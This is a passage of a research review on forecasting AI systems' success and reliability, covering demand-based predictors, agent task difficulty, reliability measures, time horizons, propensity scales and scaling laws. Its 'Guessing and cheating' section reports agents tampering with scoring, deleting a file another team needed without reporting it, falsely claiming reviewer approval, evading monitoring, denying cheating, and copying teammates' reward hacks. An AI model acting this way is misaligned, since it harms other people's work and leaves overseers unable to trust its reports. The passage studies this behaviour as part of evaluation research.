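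A stronger test would change which combinations of demands the training data covers. Researchers would choose a benchmark that the forest predicts badly and collect, say, 1,000 questions from unrelated sources with the same combinations of demands. They would add these to one forest's training data, and add 1,000 questions with combinations that are already common to a second forest's. They would train a third forest on half of the benchmark itself to estimate the best result one could reasonably expect. All three would then predict the other half. If Zhou and colleagues are right, the first forest should do nearly as well as the third, and the second should improve little. The test would have to include reasoning models, since the decline is largest for them.

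### What the predictor picks up

Predictions on a new benchmark can be good without using reasoning or knowledge demands. Zhou and colleagues trained a forest on only atypicality, volume and unguessability. Its average AUROC was 0.74 on familiar tasks, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Its improvement over chance was about 70% of the full forest's on familiar tasks and nearly 60% on new benchmarks.

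Zhou and colleagues conclude that popular benchmarks partly measure things their designers did not intend. A forest without the three values reaches 0.73 on new benchmarks, close to the full forest's 0.75, so the other ratings may contribute more than the remaining 30 or 40%. The two sets of ratings overlap, because unusual and long questions also tend to demand more reasoning and knowledge.

The overlap may be smaller in real work. Unguessability is the most important value for predicting the Llama models and the second most important for the other two families. But people seldom give a chatbot four options, so nearly every real request would have an unguessability close to 100%. With so little variation, it couldn't help to separate successes from failures. For o1, the three values already do much worse on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o.

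The benefit of a detailed demand profile also shrinks on unfamiliar material. A single difficulty rating from GPT-4o gives an average AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks, so the lead of the full set of ratings falls from 0.11 to 0.05. (The captions of two tables in the *Nature* supplement appear to be swapped, so the 0.70 is based on the comparison values printed with the tables.) For two of the DeepSeek models, the single rating ranks the questions slightly better than the full set. The full set is still much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.09 for the single rating.

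An AUROC calculated across several benchmarks can also be high even if the predictor can't tell which questions within each benchmark the model is more likely to fail. GPT-4o correctly answered 98.9% of the questions in the Date Arithmetic benchmark and 27.2% of those in ChemLLMBench. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of questions from both, and a predictor gives each question the average success rate of its benchmark. Its AUROC will be 0.88, although it is no better than chance within each benchmark. A chemist who uses GPT-4o only for chemistry couldn't use this predictor to tell which answers are more likely to be right.

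Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, demonstrate this problem with data on AI agents. When they assigned every task the average difficulty of its benchmark, they obtained an AUROC of 0.81. Even assigning the same difficulty to all tasks gave 0.72, because they had pooled strong and weak agents and a strong agent's attempts are more likely to succeed. Zhou and colleagues avoid this pooling by calculating AUROC separately for each system, but each value still covers several benchmarks. Publishing the AUROC within each benchmark would show how much of the forest's success comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

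### From test questions to real work

Even an unfamiliar benchmark resembles the training data in ways that real work does not. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that require lengthy passages or have several valid answers, so that automatic grading would be reliable. The systems also answered each question in a single reply. The researchers acknowledge that few of their tasks require interaction or adapting decisions along the way, and that more open-ended tasks may need better automatic grading.

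Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to sort out a complaint from an important customer. Someone rating the request from its wording can't tell whether it will require legal knowledge, tact or arithmetic, because that depends on emails and contracts nobody has opened yet. If the assistant asks the manager questions, the rest of the conversation will depend on what the assistant says, so nobody can rate the whole exchange in advance.

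Tools change both what a system can do and what a task demands of it. With a search engine, a system needs less knowledge of its own, but it has to decide what to look for and which results to believe. A profile measured without tools may therefore be wrong for the same model with tools. Users also learn to rephrase requests, split them into smaller steps and stop handing over the kinds of work that went badly, so the mix of tasks may have changed six months after release even if the system hasn't.

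Forecasts for real work could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Vague requests and long exchanges make failures more likely than one would predict from the ratings. But the researchers chose benchmarks that were hard for models, and some of these may be hard for reasons the scales don't cover. That would make systems look weaker at a given demand level than they are on ordinary work at the same level. Finding out which effect is larger requires a graded sample of real work.

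### Predicting whether agents will succeed

Studies of AI agents come closer to real work, especially in programming, where an agent can spend hours reading files, running programs and changing code. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict success on four programming benchmarks. Much of their material comes from real software projects, including reported bugs that an agent has to fix. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model instructions and tools. Their formula adds the abilities of the two and subtracts the difficulty of the task:

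P(success) = σ(*θ*_model + *θ*_scaffold − *β*_task)

Here σ is the same S-shaped logistic function as in ADeLe's formula. Ge and colleagues first estimate the difficulties from many agents' results, as in item response theory. They then fit a linear model that predicts difficulty from features of the task. Some features come from a language model that rates each task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy it is to check the work. Others are numerical representations of the text. The predictions were better than those based on average success rates, both for new tasks from a familiar benchmark and for benchmarks the researchers had withheld.

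Ratings of this kind can therefore provide some information about long tasks with tools. But some of the features Ge and colleagues use come from the reference solution and from the tests that decide whether the agent's code is correct, and a user with a newly reported bug has neither. A benchmark designer has both and can save money by predicting difficulty, since evaluating one agent on a popular programming benchmark costs several hundred dollars.

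The same limitation applies to *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), which reports an AUROC of 0.863 using 54 features of the reference solution, the project's code and the instructions to the agent. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, reached only 0.750 on the same data, so the features seem to interact. On 17.7% of the tasks, the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) treats this variation between attempts as a separate problem.

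Krsteski and Meyer used only features that take fewer resources to obtain than a trial run. They collected the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including programming, web navigation, mathematics and computer security. They measured each task's difficulty relative to other tasks in the same benchmark, so that a predictor would not be rewarded for recognising the benchmark. They compared the predicted and actual order of the tasks using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

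| Features | Familiar benchmarks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Numerical representation of the text | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Uncertainty of a small language model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

To compute the uncertainty feature, Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason about each task in writing, without attempting it. They then measured a smaller model's uncertainty in predicting each next word of this reasoning. This was the best single kind of feature on both familiar and new benchmarks. The numerical representation of the text was almost useless on new benchmarks, much like the word embeddings in the ADeLe experiments.

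A correlation of 0.225 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank, so these features are weak predictors of which tasks in an unfamiliar benchmark are hard. Krsteski and Meyer recommend the more modest use of ranking new candidate tasks for a benchmark that agents have already attempted. They did not use the ADeLe rubrics, which might predict difficulty better. But the two sets of results are not comparable, because the ADeLe results for new benchmarks include the easier job of telling one benchmark from another.

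Some tasks are much harder than predicted because they are impossible in the test environment or because the automatic check rejects correct work. Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for such faults wherever the predicted and observed difficulty differ a lot. A predictor trained on faulty tasks would learn to predict failures that the agent didn't cause.

### What a claim about use has to specify

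These studies still measure success on benchmarks. Anyone who uses test data to support a claim about real use needs to say what connects the two. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, propose an "evaluation contract" for a related problem. California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which occur when the automated mode switches off. The reports are useful records of each company's tests, but a lower rate of disengagements doesn't show that a company's cars are safer, because companies drive different cars on different routes.

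An evaluation contract is a written statement of the assumptions that link a measurement to a claim. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to begin with the claim or decision and then work out what evidence it requires, instead of starting with whatever data they have. The contract covers five ways the evidence and the claim can fail to match. Lin and colleagues wrote it for data from systems already in use, but the same points apply to test data. The examples in the table are for an imaginary assistant that checks rental contracts for unusual clauses.

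| Possible mismatch | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability in question and the outcome that represents it | Finding every unusual clause, as opposed to answering exam questions about law |
| Exposure | The opportunities for failure over which to calculate a rate | Missed clauses per contract checked |
| Domain | The users and conditions to which the claim applies | Residential contracts in English, uploaded by trained staff |
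| Capture | How people detect, classify and record failures | Two lawyers recheck a random sample |
| Governance | Who has access to the data and who chooses the comparison | An outside auditor sees the sample and the grading rules |

ADeLe's published results support the narrower claim that it can predict whether a model's answer to a single question from 20 text benchmarks will be marked correct by automatic graders. Anyone can use the rubrics to rate a rental contract and get a probability. Filling in the table would show that this probability is based on exam-style questions and that nobody has compared it with lawyers' findings.

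Lin and colleagues present the contract as a concept and have not tested whether it leads to better decisions. They also say it cannot remove a conflict of interest, since the company that runs a system usually has the best records of how people use it but also an interest in a favourable result. They recommend openness about methods, controlled access for outsiders and independent replication. They also recommend that developers plan records of use before release, because information that nobody collected at the time may be impossible to recover.

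Medical prediction models can perform well in development and much worse on new patients. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had passed internal tests, but when outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUROC was only 0.63. It missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Epic has since revised the model. In another case, a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth had performed well in development but reached an AUROC of only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. After researchers refitted it to local data, its AUROC rose to 0.75.

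These models predict illness, but a developer could try the same remedy when forecasting an AI system's failures. For the contract assistant, lawyers would grade its checks of a few hundred real contracts. The developer would add some of these results to the predictor's training data and keep the rest to test it. Retraining a random forest takes seconds, so almost all the expense would be for the lawyers' time. The assistant would first have to check those contracts in a limited, supervised trial, so the improved forecast would come before general release but after the first real use.

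## Why ability is not the same as reliability

A forecast can be accurate on real work and still show that a system is not dependable enough to use. An ADeLe ability score is the demand level at which a system succeeds half the time, and few people would trust a system with rental contracts if it failed on half of them. They need a reliable system, one that behaves correctly and consistently over repeated use and in varied conditions, and whose failures are foreseeable and do limited harm.

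### From 50% to 99%

Zhou and colleagues estimated the natural science ability of Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct at 4.3, a little above undergraduate level. To find the hardest questions it would answer correctly 99% of the time, set its success curve equal to 0.99 and solve for the demand level *d*:

*d* = *a* − ln(0.99 / 0.01) / *k* = 4.3 − 4.6 / *k*

Here *a* is the ability and *k* is the steepness of the curve, or how much the log odds of success fall with each level. If *k* is 1, *d* is −0.3, which is below the scale's minimum of 0, so no level qualifies. Even at level 0, the predicted success rate is only 98.7%. If *k* is 2, *d* is 2.0, which corresponds to middle school.

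| Required success rate | Highest level if log odds fall by 1 per level | Highest level if log odds fall by 2 per level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 99% | none | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | none | 0.8 |

An ability score leaves out the steepness, so it can rank two systems in the wrong order for a cautious user. A system with an ability of only 3.8 but a steepness of 3 would succeed at least 99% of the time up to level 2.3, a higher level than either version of Llama in the table reaches at that success rate. Developers could avoid this problem by publishing the 80% and 99% levels next to each ability, since the same curve gives all three.

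The 99% level would be much less certain than the 50% level, though. The natural science questions include 57 at level 2 and none at level 1. Even if Llama had answered all 57 correctly, this would only support a failure rate below about 5%. The logistic curve also assumes that failures disappear as questions get easier. If a system fails 2% of questions regardless of difficulty, perhaps because it misreads the required format, it will never reach 99% at any level, however steep its curve. Estimating this minimum failure rate would take thousands of easy questions, and ADeLe has few.

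### Tasks with many steps

Even a 99% success rate per step may be too low for an agent that has to get many steps right in a row. If a task has 50 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the agent has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of completing the task. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need a success rate of 99.98% per step, or about one error in 5,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that a single error ruins the task. An agent that runs its own code can often notice an error and fix it. If it repairs three out of four errors, its success rate on the whole task rises from 61% to 88%.

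The assumption that steps fail independently is also doubtful, because errors tend to cluster. Suppose an agent still fails 1% of steps overall on 50-step tasks. If it fails every step of the one task in 100 that involves a file format it can't read, and no other steps, it completes 99% of tasks. If no task contains more than one failed step, it completes only half. A per-step success rate of 99% is therefore compatible with a task success rate anywhere from 50% to 99%.

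Data on how success falls with task length can help to narrow this range. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results on software tasks and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. The 50% horizon is much like an ability on a single scale. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026 (the ratios are calculated from them).

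| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The order at 80% is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals (27 to 170 minutes and 52 to 159 minutes) overlap almost entirely. Still, a manager who needs four successes out of five has no reason to prefer Opus 4.6 based on these figures.

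The ratios also provide a rough test of whether an agent's errors are independent. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute's worth of work, its success rate on a task of length *t* would be e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the error rate. The 50% horizon would then be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or 3.1, times as long as the 80% horizon. All six ratios are higher, so these agents do better on long tasks than we would expect from their failures on shorter ones. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and an agent fails mostly on the ones that are too hard for it.

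METR's results for GPT-5 support this. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded on all six attempts at only one task in 64.

This pattern makes failures easier to predict. If attempts at the tasks with mixed results succeed half the time, a forecaster who knew the true success rate of every task would reach an AUROC of about 0.94, even without distinguishing between attempts at the same task. Most of GPT-5's failures were therefore predictable in principle from the task alone. The pattern also makes retrying less useful, since another attempt can help only on the tasks with mixed results.

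METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of more than 17 hours. Extending its curve, which METR fits to the logarithm of task length, gives a 99% horizon of three or four minutes. The exact figure means little, for the same reasons as Llama's 99% level, but even if it were ten times too low, the 50% horizon would be more than 20 times as long as the 99% horizon. METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher success rates, so the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons may stay roughly the same as models improve.

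These figures don't include the newest systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current set of tasks in January, already acknowledged that few of the tasks were too hard for the latest models. METR now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a given length of time in given conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition does not yet work for AI agents, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure when an agent reaches the right result in an unsafe way, and nobody can list the websites, tools and instructions it will encounter. They instead looked for concerns that recur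 in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and other fields where failures are dangerous, and turned them into twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same result |
| | Types of action | Whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
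| | Resources | Whether cost and time stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools fail or time out |
| | Environment | How much remains when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | How much remains when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident on tasks it gets right (AUROC) |
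| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent keeps to its rules |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when it does not |

They designed the measures to be separate from accuracy. Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds five times out of five, and also if it fails all five times. If it succeeds three times out of five, the task scores 0.04. An agent that can do nothing at all is perfectly consistent by this measure. (With only five attempts per task, an agent whose successes were pure coin tosses would still average 0.2, so low scores are worse than they look.)

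Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent talks to users and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the main analysis uses the other 26.

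Each agent attempted every task five times, with random word choice switched off where possible. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked its actions for violations such as wrong charges or skipped identity checks.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and close to none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and their costs varied widely between runs. They mostly chose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to approach a task.

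Surprisingly, most models in the robustness tests coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A demand profile would probably miss this kind of failure, since two requests with the same meaning should get the same ratings.

Recent models broke the rules less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

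The overall score depends on accuracy more than intended. It averages consistency, robustness and one minus the Brier score, which depends on the success rate. An agent with 60% accuracy that always states 60% confidence gets 0.76 on this last part, and one with 90% for both gets 0.91. Rising accuracy should therefore have raised the overall score, which makes its small gains more striking.

The study is also limited to two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and a single scaffold for each. Another scaffold could have produced quite different results. Benchmark errors affected measured calibration too: most agents looked better calibrated on the 26 checked τ-bench tasks than on the full benchmark, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

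Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the public leaderboard that accompanies the study, currently lists similar findings. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has made little progress overall. In the study, discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

Agents can become better calibrated without getting better at telling their successes from their failures. Suppose an agent always states 95% confidence. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, its calibration error falls from 45 percentage points to five, but its stated confidence still doesn't identify a single failure. This effect would produce the pattern on the leaderboard, though it's unclear whether it explains the trend. A company that wants people to check only the doubtful results needs discrimination, so the improvement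 in calibration helps it little.

These confidence ratings also come after the agent has finished, so they can help someone decide whether to check a result, but not whether to give the agent the task. An outside predictor based on demand ratings could help with that earlier decision, but nobody has tested one on the same tasks.

### Guessing and cheating

A system may also fail at a task that is well within its abilities because of a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way. One example is guessing, where a system that doesn't know an answer makes one up instead of saying so.

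Two systems that each answer 60% of questions correctly can differ in how often they give wrong answers, because a system can also decline to answer. If one system answers 60% of the remaining questions wrongly and declines the rest, it gives wrong answers to 24% of all questions. If the other answers only 5% of the remaining questions wrongly and declines the rest, it gives wrong answers to 2% of all questions.

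ADeLe records only whether an answer is correct, so the two systems could have identical ability profiles. One of its 18 scales covers recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, but a system that recognises those limits may still guess.

Cheating is a different problem because it can look like success. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

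GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates for the three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so one model's rate is a poor guide to the rate of another model from the same developer.

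Undetected cheating also distorts measurements of ability. METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on so many tasks. According to Metavert, the model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. In a separate report in May 2026, METR found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

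Other evaluators have run into the same problem. NIST, the US standards agency, describes cases of "solution contamination", in which an agent finds information that the test's designers did not mean it to have. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most did not admit it when asked. A predictor trained on such results would learn to forecast success on tasks where an honest attempt would have failed.

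A model's cheating rate may not be a fixed trait. Still, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating when little is at stake is a warning for uses where more is. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 that gives this view some support. In that study, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

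How often an agent cheats also depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions while working on tasks. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tested such an agent only on its own would badly underestimate how often it cheats in a team.

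AI systems may also behave differently in use than in tests. The closest evidence from real use is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of the sessions, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved their work. They evaded monitoring in about as many sessions.

### Putting propensities on scales

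A guessing or cheating rate, like a benchmark score, changes with the questions or scenarios in the test. Scales like those for abilities might also work for propensities, but this is harder because more of a propensity is not always better. Extra knowledge of chemistry shouldn't make a system worse at chemistry, whereas a system with too little caution makes up answers and one with too much withholds answers it knows.

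Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a way around this. Several of them also worked on ADeLe. Instead of a single demand level, they give each question a band of suitable propensities, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*. If *θ* is the system's propensity, its chance of success is

P = *A* × σ(*k*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*k*(*u* − *θ*))

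where σ is again the logistic function. The first factor is small when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. The constant *A* makes the chance of success 1 in the middle of the band, and the steepness *k* increases for narrow bands so that the chance stays close to one half at the limits. Without an upper limit, the formula turns back into the ordinary curve for abilities.

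One example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is correct because it is worth $15 on average, more than either of the others. A very reckless system would choose the $500 gamble, and an overcautious one the certain $10. The band for this question is set at −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion from −3 to +3. With a basic steepness of 1, the formula gives a system at −1 a 100% chance of choosing correctly, a system at 1 about 54%, and a system at 3 about 4%.

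Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this with four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (speaking on matters one knows nothing about). They wrote about 250 easy questions for each, so that failures would come from the propensity and not from a lack of ability. They then instructed 12 models to behave in ways ranging from one extreme to the other. For most models and propensities, the correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9.

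This shows that the scales detect deliberate changes in behaviour. It also means that a measured propensity applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, so a company that writes its own instructions would have to measure the propensities again. Models also differ without such instructions. On the ultracrepidarianism scale, which runs from −3 to +3, the 12 models ranged from −0.71 to 0.64.

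Adding ratings for propensities has improved predictions only slightly so far. The researchers trained random forests on the 18 ADeLe demand ratings, then added the propensity ratings. On 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the text provided, this raised the average AUROC by about 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks, it made almost no difference when the forests had trained on the same benchmark, but it raised the AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of the training data, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. As in the main ADeLe experiments, the forests used ratings of the questions rather than the systems' measured levels, so this is only indirect evidence that a propensity profile predicts failure.

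The follow-up *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extends the list. It provides rubrics and 8,376 machine-written questions for 28 propensities, including conscientiousness, competitiveness and the need for power. The researchers had GPT-5.1 use the rubrics to assign each question a band, then compared this with the band the question was written for. GPT-5.1 matched both limits of the band exactly for 30.5% of the questions. It came within one level on both limits for 83.2%, though a one-level margin is fairly loose on a seven-level scale.

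Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this is a test of internal consistency, because the same rubrics guided both the writing and rating of the questions. They have not yet measured any AI system with the new battery. They also warn that categories from human psychology could suggest misleading explanations of machine behavior.

The battery has a scale for guessing, which it calls ultracrepidarianism, but none for cheating. A band may be the wrong model for cheating anyway, since there is no healthy minimum. Researchers could instead rate how tempting a situation makes it to cheat, with higher levels for situations where the agent can see and edit the tests, or where its teammates have cheated without punishment. They could then plot each system's cheating rate against the level of temptation, much as ADeLe plots success against demand. The 50% point on this curve would be of little use,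 because a developer would want to know the level of temptation at which a system cheats even once in 100 or 1,000 runs. Measuring that would take as much data as finding the 99% level of an ability.

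## Predicting systems that were never evaluated

The ADeLe forecasts described so far all concern systems that had answered thousands of questions. A developer with a new model has fewer results, or none, and has to use evidence from other systems. How much they can rely on that evidence depends on how closely the new model is related to the tested systems.

| Situation | Available evidence | What it permits |
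|---|---|---|
| Evaluators can run the new system on the full battery | Its own answers to thousands of questions | A complete ability profile and a predictor of its own |
| Evaluators can run it on only a few questions | About 100 answers, plus other systems' results | Rough forecasts for questions of familiar kinds |
| It is a new size or version in a known family | The trend among its relatives | A forecast of its average scores, even before training |
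| It comes from another family, or is a known model with new tools or instructions | Results from unrelated systems or the old set-up | Mainly knowledge of which tasks are hard for most systems |

A model family is a group of models that share a developer, architecture and training recipe, and differ mainly in size or version.

### Running the full battery

If evaluators can run the new system on all the questions, they don't need to extrapolate from other systems. As Zhou and colleagues stress, a profile is independent of other systems, so the new system doesn't have to resemble any earlier one. A developer can measure the profile and train a predictor on the same answers before release.

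ADeLe-Light has only 6,179 questions, which saves much of the cost. It also gives the predictor fewer answers to learn from, but this may matter little. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) trained predictors of this kind on about 20,000 questions and on a random 3,000 of them. The AUROC was usually about the same, but it differed more when they tested the predictors on arithmetic after training them without it.

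The profile applies only to the version of the model that was tested. If the developer trains it further, someone has to run the questions again.

### Testing on a hundred questions

A hundred answers are too few for an ability profile. With 18 scales and five levels above zero, there would be about one question for each combination of scale and level. Even a single success rate is imprecise. If a system gets 80 of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval extends about eight percentage points either way.

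Pacchiardi and colleagues use earlier models' results to predict how a new model will perform. They choose 100 reference questions that many earlier models have answered and train a single "generic" assessor on the earlier models' results. For each prediction, the assessor receives a description of the question, such as its similarity to each reference question, and a list of which reference questions the model got right. A new model has to answer only the 100 reference questions. If it failed several that resemble the question being predicted, the assessor can lower its estimate of the model's chance of success.

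The researchers tested the predictor on models quite unlike those it was trained on. One collection had 4,285 questions and 30 models from many developers. They trained the predictor on 18 models, used four to choose the best set-up and tested it on the remaining eight, which were all the Anthropic and Meta models in the collection. The other collection had 37,529 reasoning questions and 14 OpenAI models, from which they withheld all four versions of GPT-4 for testing.

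On familiar kinds of questions, the generic assessor was only slightly worse than one trained on all of the new model's own answers. It usually matched or beat two simpler methods, one that used only the new model's 100 answers and one that used only the earlier models' results. Random reference questions worked about as well as carefully selected ones.

On unfamiliar kinds of questions, such as law or causal reasoning, the predictions were mostly poor and no method was clearly best. In some of these tests, even the assessor trained on the new model's full results did badly, so a lack of answers was not the main problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict on new material. But their assessors relied on numerical representations of each question's text, and similar representations also failed on new benchmarks in the ADeLe experiments, where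 demand ratings did much better. Neither team tried combining the 100 answers with demand ratings, which is an obvious next step.

The study reports only AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities were calibrated. It also predates most of today's reasoning models.

The choice of questions can matter more when the aim is to rank models. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), researchers estimated the difficulty of test questions using 14 OpenAI, Meta and Google models. They then used small sets of questions to rank three models from other families: Mixtral, Qwen and Nova. They scored the rankings from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the reverse.

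A fixed set of questions, chosen because they separated the first 14 models well, produced a perfect ranking in five cases. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, it scored −0.27 and −0.33 on the two measures, and the results contained no sign that the order was wrong. An adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers, scored 0.57 and 0.87. On average, the adaptive test scored 0.76, the fixed set 0.63 and random questions 0.58. These averages are uncertain because only three models were ranked, but the fixed set's negative scores on TruthfulQA show that questions that separate known models well may not do so for a new family.

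### A new size or version in a known family

Sometimes the system doesn't exist yet. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know how well a language model will perform before paying for an extremely expensive training run. The company can estimate this from smaller models in the same family, because performance tends to rise predictably with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law.

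An ordinary scaling law covers one model family, which may have only three to five models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combines 77 publicly available models from 21 families. It uses principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to condense each model's scores on common benchmarks into three numbers, which account for about 97% of the variation between models. The first number, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounts for nearly 80%.

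Their method has two parts. Write *S* for a model's three numbers, *C* for its training compute and *p* for its success rate on some harder task. Then, approximately,

*S* = *θ*_f ln *C* + *ν*_f

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* · *S* + *α*

The constants *θ*_f and *ν*_f differ between families because some families gain more ability from the same compute. The constants *β* and *α* depend on the task and are the same for every family. For a planned model in a known family, a developer uses the first equation to estimate *S* from the compute budget and the second to estimate the success rate from *S*. For a finished model from an unknown family, they can calculate *S* from its ordinary benchmark scores, so they need only the second equation.

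Steady progress can look sudden under the second equation. Suppose a family succeeds on 12% of a task's questions with 10^22 operations and on 27% with 10^23. The log odds have risen from −2 to −1. If they keep rising by one for each tenfold increase in compute, the success rate will be 50% at 10^24 and 73% at 10^25.

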